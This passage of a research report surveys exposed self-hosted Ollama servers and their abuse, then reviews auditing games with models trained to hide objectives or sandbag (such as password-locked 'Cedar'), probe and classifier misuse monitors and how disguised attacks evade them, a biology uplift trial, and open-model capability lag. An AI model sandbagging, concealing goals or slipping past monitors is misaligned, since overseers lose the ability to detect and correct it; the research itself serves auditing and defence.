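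The hosts mostly ran Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models. The most common model size, found on 26% of hosts, was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Of the quantizations the scanners saw, 72% used 4 bits and 19% used 16. SentinelLABS attributes the prevalence of 4-bit models to limited hardware. Memory is certainly a constraint, but 4 bits is also Ollama's usual default, so many operators may not have chosen it deliberately. Nearly half the hosts used the same format, so a flaw in how software handles it could affect all of them at once.

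#### Tools and missing guardrails

About 48% of the hosts advertised tool use, which means that the model can use other software to run code, search files or call a web service. SentinelLABS considers an open server with these abilities the most serious risk in the study. If the model is connected to a company's documents, for example, a stranger could ask it which passwords they mention. However, Ollama's label means that a model supports tools, and a model can have the label even if nobody has connected any. The 48% is therefore an upper limit on the share of hosts where a stranger could have used tools, at least among hosts that responded correctly.

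At least 201 hosts, about one in 870, had standard "uncensored" prompts, which tell the model to ignore its safety training. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the prompts that servers exposed.

Reuters, in a report carried by Newsmax, gave a broader figure from the same study. The researchers could see system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, for roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harm, including hacking, fraud, hate speech and, in some cases, sexual abuse material involving children. If both shares are right, the researchers saw a potentially harmful prompt on about 1.9% of all the models. The rate among the prompts they couldn't see could be higher or lower than 7.5%.

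A worrying prompt does not prove that a crime took place, since people may never have used the model for the purpose the researchers feared. The absence of such a prompt is little reassurance, because a stranger who can create models on an open server can add one.

### Why other counts differ

Other companies have published totals from about 1,100 to about 300,000. Most of the spread comes from how long they looked, where they searched and what they counted as open.

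Rapid7, another security company, counted 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. That figure covers one day, so it is more comparable to the estimate of 25,000 a day than to the total of 175,108. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 also warned that such statistics should leave out likely honeypots. Honeypots are fake servers that researchers set up to watch attackers, and a scan that fails to recognise them overcounts the servers left open through carelessness.

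In September 2025, Cisco searched Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and found 1,139 Ollama servers, more than 1,000 of them in the first ten minutes. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* acknowledges that the method misses servers that Shodan has not indexed or that use an unusual port. In April 2026, insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reported about 25,000 Ollama servers on Shodan. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the 22-fold difference, because SentinelLABS and Censys were already finding far more servers than Cisco in 2025. Cisco's tool probably retrieved only some of the servers Shodan had indexed.

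Unlike most scans, Cisco's checked which servers worked by sending each one a harmless test question. Only 214, or about 19%, answered with a live model. The rest accepted connections but had no model loaded, although a stranger might have been able to add one. SentinelLABS found that hosts most often had two or three models, so Cisco's share of empty servers may not be typical.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed endpoints, only 2% of which had a login gate. This larger total covers AI endpoints in general, not just Ollama. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a warning about a software flaw, gives an even larger estimate of about 300,000 internet-facing Ollama servers. Its summary lists no dates or search method with the number, which exceeds even the total that SentinelLABS reached over 293 days. The lower figures deserve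 more trust until Cyera's method can explain the gap.

| Company or author | When | Count | What was counted |
|---|---|---:|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Over 293 days | 175,108 | Ollama hosts that appeared at least once |
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | Ollama servers that its tool found through Shodan |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Ollama servers without a login |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | About 25,000 | Shodan results for Ollama |
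| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 | Estimate of internet-facing Ollama servers |
| Mysterium VPN | September 2026 | 36,769 | AI endpoints |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Open Ollama servers on one day |

Country rankings also change with the method. China came first in the 293-day study, the United States in Cisco's and LeakIX's, and Germany in Rapid7's. If all these scans were good samples of the same servers, their rankings should agree more closely.

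Intruder used a different method, searching public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption, and reported a million exposed AI targets. This method is good at finding servers with a domain name but poor at finding home computers that have only a numerical address. The million figure also covers many kinds of service, so it is not comparable to any of the Ollama figures.

The companies in the table all sell security or privacy products, and high counts help sales. That is no reason to dismiss their work, and Rapid7 warned about decoys even though excluding them would lower this kind of headline figure. But the highest count is more than 260 times the lowest, so a newspaper that quotes one of them without its method tells readers very little.

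### Traces of strangers

An open port shows only that a stranger could have accessed the server, so Rapid7 looked for signs that someone had. It checked the list of models on each server, because a model's name appears there when a visitor downloads or creates it. It found suspicious names on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). Cornelißen gives the main types of suspicious name, and one server could have several.

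| Trace in the list of models | Servers |
|---|---:|
| Marker names, some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models fetched from a bare numerical internet address | 1,817 |
| Models from free tunnels or throwaway download sites | 1,721 |
| The names of three well-known closed models together, probably on small renamed models | 1,190 |
| Coded file paths, some pointing to password files | 55 |

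When a server fetches a model from an outside address, the owner of that address can learn that the server accepts commands from strangers and can connect to the outside. An attacker can use this as an easy test before trying anything else. On the 55 servers with file paths, someone seems to have been trying to get passwords, cloud settings and, in ten cases, the server's private Ollama key. The pattern resembles attempts to exploit a flaw that Ollama fixed in 2024. Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers ran and found no proof that anyone had obtained the files.

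The 54.8% may understate intrusion, because a visitor who only sends questions to an existing model adds nothing to the list and a careful intruder can delete an entry. It may also overstate intrusion, because a curious researcher could have left some of the markers or an owner could have chosen an odd name.

About 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's own data centres. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account on that server, a stranger could also run these models at the owner's expense without having to break in. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in, and it found no confirmed case of this abuse.

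### Reselling other people's models

Some people who search for open servers want to sell access to them. In January 2026, IT Brew reported that unknown groups had asked decoy servers 27,000 times how many states there are in the United States. An answer confirms that a model is running, and its wording helps the caller identify the model. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise, which ran some of the decoys, thought that brokers could use the results as a catalogue.

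Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, described such a trade the same month. In its account, summarized in The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026), the operators first scanned the internet for Ollama, vLLM and other servers that follow OpenAI's request format. They then tested the quality of the answers and offered access at a discount through their own website. Pillar traced the operation to a person using the name Hecker and called it the first such marketplace that anyone had fully attributed.

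Others use an open server themselves. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* recorded three operators who used its decoys to power their own AI agents, two of which were tools for testing or attacking computer systems. Sysdig described another intruder who used an Ollama server with a public address and no login, and so didn't need to exploit a software flaw. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) described an AI agent that attackers had built to take over exposed models, steal login details and mine cryptocurrency.

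Most of the models on exposed servers are small enough to run on a laptop, so a person with the skill to find such a server could often run the same model at home. They are more likely to use the server because it offers high volume at no cost and some anonymity. Sysdig notes that an open server has no quota and no usage charge, and that any requests the model makes to other systems come from the victim's address. If that address belongs to a household, websites may mistake an automated attack for an ordinary visitor. Customers of a resale service gain more, since they don't need the skill to find a server or a machine that can run the model.

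Stolen access to hosted models seems to be a bigger business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims billed hundreds of thousands of dollars for fraudulent cloud use. The intruders in these cases most often used stolen login details, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). One service sold unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. A supplier of that service used a victim's keys to make more than 500,000 model requests in less than eight hours, which left a bill of nearly $1 million.

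Google's incident team mostly sees companies with large cloud accounts. Individuals rarely notice when a stranger uses the model on their home server, let alone hire such a team, so the cases may understate the use of open servers. They do show that when a thief uses a stolen key for a hosted service, the provider's account records and logs lead first to the victim.

### Software flaws

Even a careful operator depends on the software being secure. The most widely reported flaw of 2026, which Cyera named Bleeding Llama, was in the part of Ollama that loads GGUF files. It was an out-of-bounds read, an error in which a program reads memory beyond the data it should be reading. Anyone who could reach a server could obtain fragments of its memory without a login, and these might contain system prompts, passwords for other services or parts of other users' conversations. Cyera rated the flaw's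 severity 9.1 out of 10.

Headlines about the Ollama flaw exaggerated how many servers were at risk. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) warned that the flaw could put more than 300,000 servers at risk, and SecurityWeek used a similar number. Both figures came from Cyera's estimate of all Ollama servers exposed to the internet, including those without the flaw. Ollama had released a corrected version on 25 February, ten weeks before Cyera announced the problem, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). Only exposed servers that had not been updated were at risk, and Cyera's estimate does not count those separately.

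NewMaxx also described flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows that could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. The flaws were still unfixed on 10 May, so NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates temporarily. Users who did so had to install the fix for Bleeding Llama by hand, which beginners are the least likely to do.

Programs that sit in front of a model can also have flaws. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to many different models and often holds the keys to paid services. Help Net Security mentions an attacker who exploited a flaw in one such gateway during a break-in. In a case like this, the gateway gives the intruder a route to hosted models that the victim pays for.

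### Fixes, and who applies them

The simplest fix is to leave Ollama on its default address. Docker users can get the same protection by adding 127.0.0.1 to the port setting in the example command. Operators who need remote access can use a private network or put Ollama behind a web server that requires a login and encryption. Cornelißen also recommends installing updates, allowing downloads only from known sites, and turning off Ollama's cloud features if nobody needs them.

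Cisco also recommends limiting the number of requests and regularly searching Shodan for one's own servers. It suggests changing the default port and removing the program's name from replies. These two changes make a server harder to find but don't restrict access to it. If many operators made only these changes, published counts would fall, but strangers who searched more thoroughly could still use the servers.

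Once a stranger has been on a server, Cornelißen advises the owner to disconnect it, preserve the records, replace every password the intruder could have accessed and set the server up again from scratch. Deleting an unfamiliar model is not enough, because the intruder may also have copied passwords or changed other settings.

The evidence on whether operators take these steps is thin and mixed. In 2024, Legit Security found hundreds of open-source model servers and related databases leaking private data. Owners later secured most of the affected servers, according to OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024), an AI-generated summary in a public database of incidents. That suggests owners respond when someone draws attention to a leak. But Rapid7's scan found that some of the marker names strangers had left in June 2026 were still there in November, so the owners of those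 servers had apparently not checked their lists of models in five months.

Censys found over 60% more AI tools on the public internet than nine months earlier (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*). This doesn't prove that operators have become more careless. If the number of people running these tools doubled in the same period, a smaller share of them would be exposed than before. Mysterium's figure of 2% of endpoints with a login gate has a similar limitation, because the scan misses servers on private networks.

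A rough comparison suggests that most people keep the safe default. The estimate of 25,000 reachable servers a day is about 0.25% of the 10 million monthly users that Morgan claims. The two numbers come from different years, and one person can run several servers, but even if the exposed share were ten times higher, it would be only 2.5%.

Advice to individual users will therefore reach mostly people who don't need it. Companies that rent out servers are better placed to reach the people who do. Insecurestack blames firms such as Hetzner, Contabo and OVH for advertising ready-made set-ups for running models without explaining the risks well. These firms could add a login to the set-ups. Ollama could also require a key only when an operator opens the program to other machines, which would not affect people who use it only on their own laptops. LeakIX reported in February 2026 that Ollama's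 maintainers had no plans to add authentication.

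## Controlled tests of inspection as oversight

Reading a model's activations is worthwhile only if it reveals something to a reviewer that the prompts and replies would not. To test this, researchers need a model with a known fault, and the easiest way to get one is to plant the fault themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

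### Games with human auditors

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential early test by Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for the hidden aim found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read replies.

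The result supports giving auditors deep access, but the fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so the game can't show how much inspection contributed. SAEs helped the auditors, but ordinary semantic search of the training data also worked well.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, set auditors a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The auditors had to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. A model that sandbags on a test of hacking skill could reach the public with too few safeguards.

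A red team prepared five models for a blue team to audit. Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to copy the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

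The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

To win, the team had to give every sandbagger an estimate of 90% or more and every harmless model 50% or less, which probably pushed its estimates towards the extremes. The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second.

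The transcripts misled the auditors because Cedar made the natural mistakes of a weaker model. After the first phase, the auditors named Cedar as the only model they would confidently deploy. They were most suspicious of Yew, a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing, because they expected better answers from a model of its apparent size.

The probes did better than the transcripts. The blue team had trained them on true and false statements that followed an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores across many tests, but the team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. Double negatives set off false alarms in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors had no clean way to correct for this. The test was also easier than those the probes might face elsewhere, because the rules barred the red team from training its models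 to defeat white-box detectors.

Retraining worked best. After the blue team trained Cedar on one correct answer to a test question, Cedar's scores jumped. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, where Taylor and colleagues later measured a rise of 35 percentage points. But models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend retraining mainly for removing sandbagging, which is easier than proving that a model was doing it.

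### An AI agent as auditor

Games with human teams are slow, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off fake solutions to impossible programming problems as real ones. They taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The combinations produced 56 models.

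The agent could chat with the model in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Each set-up had 16 runs per model.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
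| Forced openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. Generated user messages are the model's guesses at what a user might say next, and they can reveal the kind of conversation it was trained on. A forced opening makes the reply begin with words the agent chooses. None of these methods reads activations. Without the helper model to write many varied prompts, all three did about as well as plain chat, so their gain over plain chat came from using them more thoroughly.

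White-box tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The five tools raised average success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they made a large difference in one case. A model in the easiest group was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat. With an SAE it succeeded in 8 runs, because it used features for regulation and criticism of government to choose its questions. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

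In other cases, the agent missed evidence that was available. For one of the models that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding. Honesty steering made the investigations worse, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. A stronger agent might make better use of the same readings, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help with their tools.

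The label "black-box" also obscures the fact that open weights can help an auditor who never looks at activations. All three of the best tools need some control over the raw text that enters the model, including the markers that separate a user's turn from the reply. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, whereas hosted chat services often restrict it.

### What planted behaviours cannot show

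A planted behaviour comes from short, deliberate training on one theme. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small and readable part of the model's activations, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than a fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training. In their tests, the agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group's behaviours are more like natural faults.

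*How to train your model organism* (2026) examined this problem in medical models with planted gender or race biases. An AI auditor had 15 turns per investigation, and each white-box reading used two of them. One tool's output contained less evidence of the bias for gender-biased models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), but more for race-biased models that were more accurate on medical tasks (+0.49). An auditing score thus partly reflects how the researchers made the model.

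Taylor and colleagues think their test could make sandbagging look either easier or harder to detect than it really is. A model that sandbags because of a password may reveal its hidden abilities after very little training, while one that sandbags for its own reasons might resist that training. But a model that plans to sandbag may also write its plan where an auditor can read it, which Cedar never did.

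Auditors can't learn from either game how often to expect a fault. Every model in AuditBench has one, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. The sandbagging game did include three harmless models, and the auditors wrongly flagged all three at first. A real auditor examines one model, which may have no fault, and nobody reveals the answer afterwards. Researchers could test auditors in more realistic conditions by collecting faults that users found in released models and giving the old weights to auditors who don't know about the faults.

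### Probes and SAEs against simple baselines

Many uses of inspection are narrower than a full audit. An operator may already know what to look for, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and need only a reliable detector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs improve such detectors. It used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical.

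The baselines were five standard classifiers, including the simple linear probe, trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE version used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. Kantamneni and colleagues scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

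They then imagined a researcher who tries every available method on practice data and applies the best one to fresh data. Adding SAEs to the options slightly lowered the average score on fresh data, with the researcher picking them for 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding them also did not raise the average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with a linear probe, SAEs did not help when many labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts.

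Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make SAEs look good. In their first comparison, which used only the last token of each text, SAEs won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAEs could use every token, they won on 19.6%. That figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

Features with readable names might still help a researcher see what a classifier has learned. On a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a punctuation feature separated the two fairly well because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. This exposed a flaw in the data, but a linear probe led to the same discovery. On a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, however, a single SAE feature classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than the ordinary probe. The labels treated as correct came from a vote of three language models, so they may also contain errors.

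At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar result on a safety task. They trained detectors of harmful intent and tested them on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, worked on both.

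*Position* (2025), a paper in defence of SAEs, accepts these results but argues that they apply to detecting concepts researchers have already chosen, and that SAEs are more promising for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The distinction is fair, and an auditor's job is mostly discovery. AuditBench tests something close to discovery, and SAEs helped greatly there with one planted behaviour but little in general.

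*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the concepts behind them. Real activations may behave differently, but an auditor shouldn't treat a feature's name as a finding until an experiment on the model confirms it.

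### Misuse monitors at Google and Anthropic

Simple probes have made the most progress in practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built detectors for prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash to help with cyberattacks. The obvious design, a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, failed on long prompts because a 50-token harmful request barely changes the average over a 900,000-token prompt. The design they chose scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score.

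The table compares both probes with a text-only detector, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reads and judges the prompt. "Disguised attacks" are requests that another model rewrote as stories.

| | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
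| Missed disguised attacks | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe missed more than two in five of the disguised attacks. Its weighted error was still only 2.64%, because that measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against people who adapt to the defence.

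False alarms count this heavily because attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. A million prompts then include 100 attacks, and at its detection rate for short prompts, the probe would catch about 91 of them. It would also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, or about 77 for every attack it caught. A company can't refuse every flagged prompt, but it can check them more carefully. When Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide.

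Google has since put such probes into public versions of Gemini. The published scores come from test sets, not from the deployed probes. Outsiders can't repeat the main tests, which rely partly on Google's user traffic, but they can check the methods on the open models and public data that the paper also covers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for guarding against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model is writing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would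 have refused 0.05% of queries. An earlier system described in 2025 had refused 0.38%, but the last version before the probes were added refused only 0.036%.

Anthropic also paid people to break the system. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in an older system in 695,000 attempts, so the rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts. The lower rate is based on a single success, so one more would double it. With great effort and automated tools, experts outside the paid programme had already found methods that broke the preceding version on most questions.

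Cunningham and colleagues also provide the best evidence that activations help detect attacks beyond what the text alone shows. They tested detectors on about 7,000 recorded attempts to break Claude's safeguards. A probe that reads activations did almost as well as a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 that read the conversation. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, and also beat a pair of text classifiers. The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, so each caught some attacks that the other missed. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the same data they used for the test, which inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

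The published rates come from Anthropic's own programme, and no outsider can recalculate them because the weights, training data and traffic are private. The UK and US government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI provided a partial check by attacking various versions of the system.

White-box methods also appear in safety reviews before release. Blum and colleagues cite Anthropic's published audits from 2025 and 2026, which combine several such methods. Readers can judge the reasoning in these audits but must take the measurements on trust, because they cannot run the same probe on the same weights.

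### Access for outside auditors

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts will miss faults and may wrongly clear a model. With the weights, auditors can search for harmful prompts more efficiently, examine activations and test whether a little training brings out a hidden ability. Bucknall and Trager had proposed an intermediate option in 2023 called structured access, in which a developer gives researchers an interface with more control than ordinary customers get.

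Developers have two strong objections to giving auditors deep access. The weights are worth a great deal of money, and a thief needs to steal them only once. Deep access can also reveal trade secrets about how a developer builds its models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work through a controlled interface, on the company's premises, or under legal penalties for leaks. NDIF shows that a controlled interface can work technically, since its users edit activations without receiving the weights. But its users study open-weight models, so a leak would do the provider little harm.

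The auditing games suggest that developers could give auditors much of the access they need without handing over the model's weights. The method that exposed Cedar requires training a copy of the model and retesting it, which a company can offer as a service. The best tools in AuditBench require control over the raw prompt. Only probes, SAEs and similar methods require activations, and these methods helped auditors least consistently. Cedar is a good counterexample if a developer cites this as a reason to refuse access to activations, because its activations looked suspicious even though its transcripts looked innocent.

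The question matters in practice to the external auditors that six American companies have promised to hire. An auditor who sees only a company's own summary of its white-box tests can confirm little more than that the tests took place.

### Who runs the monitor

Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model without permission. A university can audit the same file a hospital is about to install, and the hospital can run a probe on its own server and keep the readings private. But an audit covers only the file the auditors tested, so a copy that someone has trained further needs a new audit.

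None of this restrains a person who runs a model at home in order to misuse it. A probe, like a filter, is separate from the weights, so criminals would leave it out even though honest operators might install it. A law could require companies that rent out models to monitor them, since the authorities can find and fine a company. To enforce such a law against home users, the authorities would have to find them first, and by then a probe would add little to the evidence already on the user's disk.

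Exposed servers are a partial exception, because the person misusing the model is a stranger and the owner is usually honest. The owner could use a probe to flag the stranger's requests. But an owner who hasn't set up a login is unlikely to install and check a probe, and a login would keep the stranger out more reliably.

Better monitoring of hosted models can also push attackers to open-weight models. Suppose that 80 of 100 attackers use a hosted model whose monitor stops 90% of them, while 20 run their own models. The monitor stops 72 attackers, and 28 get through. If 40 of the 80 then switch to an open-weight model that serves them equally well, the monitor still stops 90% of those who remain, but that is only 36 attackers, and 64 get through. How many would switch depends on whether open models are good enough for the job and how easily people can remove the models' refusals.

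## Controlled tests of misuse and of safeguards in open models

To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have a model's help with similar people who don't. For dangerous subjects, they also need a safe substitute for the real task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology.

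### A laboratory trial with novices

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Seventy-six were randomly assigned to a group that had the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All of them first took a four-hour course in using language models.

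Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

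Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The observed rates were far lower, and at those rates a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

People with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But leaving out people who dropped out can make two randomly chosen groups less alike, so the first comparison is more reliable.

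After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice with only the internet had a 20% chance, a novice with a model would have about a 28% chance, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. People with models also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models completed the step than of people with only the internet.

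A modest gain is therefore more likely than none, but the trial can't rule out a small loss or a gain large enough to worry a security official. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues preregistered the main outcome and blinded the judges, which limits how much a funder could have influenced that result.

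The participants' own accounts suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users, and 40% of the group with model access never uploaded a photograph to a model. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, which beginners had no way to notice.

### What the trial leaves open for newer and self-hosted models

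Better models could fix that last problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and confirmed that the models had frequently given wrong advice. The transcripts suggest that this advice was one barrier for beginners. Some biosecurity experts had thought that beginners fail mainly because they lack tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that comes only with practice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2026 models were more accurate than those from mid-2025, and that a 2026 model gave the right recommendations on choices that an older one had got wrong.

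This makes the trial a poor guide to current models, but the reanalysis doesn't show how much more those models would help. Better advice removes one obstacle, but users still have to do the laboratory work by hand. A new laboratory trial would be needed to measure how much difference the better advice makes.

The trial is also an imperfect guide to self-hosted models. Its conditions resembled self-hosting in that the companies' safety classifiers were off, but the participants used hosted models, and the best open-weight models were somewhat weaker at the time. Open-weight models have since caught up with those in the trial in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's o3 scores 147.3 and GPT-5, the strongest model that participants could use, scores 150.0. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese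 company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, and the index does not measure laboratory skills.

The trial compared people who had a model with people who had none, so even a perfect repeat with an open model would not measure the marginal risk of an open release. A trial could measure that risk with three groups: one with only the internet, one with an ordinary hosted model, and one with a self-hosted model. A fourth group, given the same weights as the self-hosted group but no easy serving software, would show how much the software adds to the risk.

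### How far open models trail

Without such trials, researchers estimate how long open models take to match the best closed ones. They usually find the closed model that an open one matches on a set of tests and count the months between their releases.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released by Zhipu (Z.ai) in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

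In a longer test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. In 2025, its unpublished tests had shown open models six to ten months behind closed ones.

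Other estimates range from three to eight months.

| Source of estimate | Published | Open models | Tasks | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Leading models | General | About 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Leading models | General | 4 on average |
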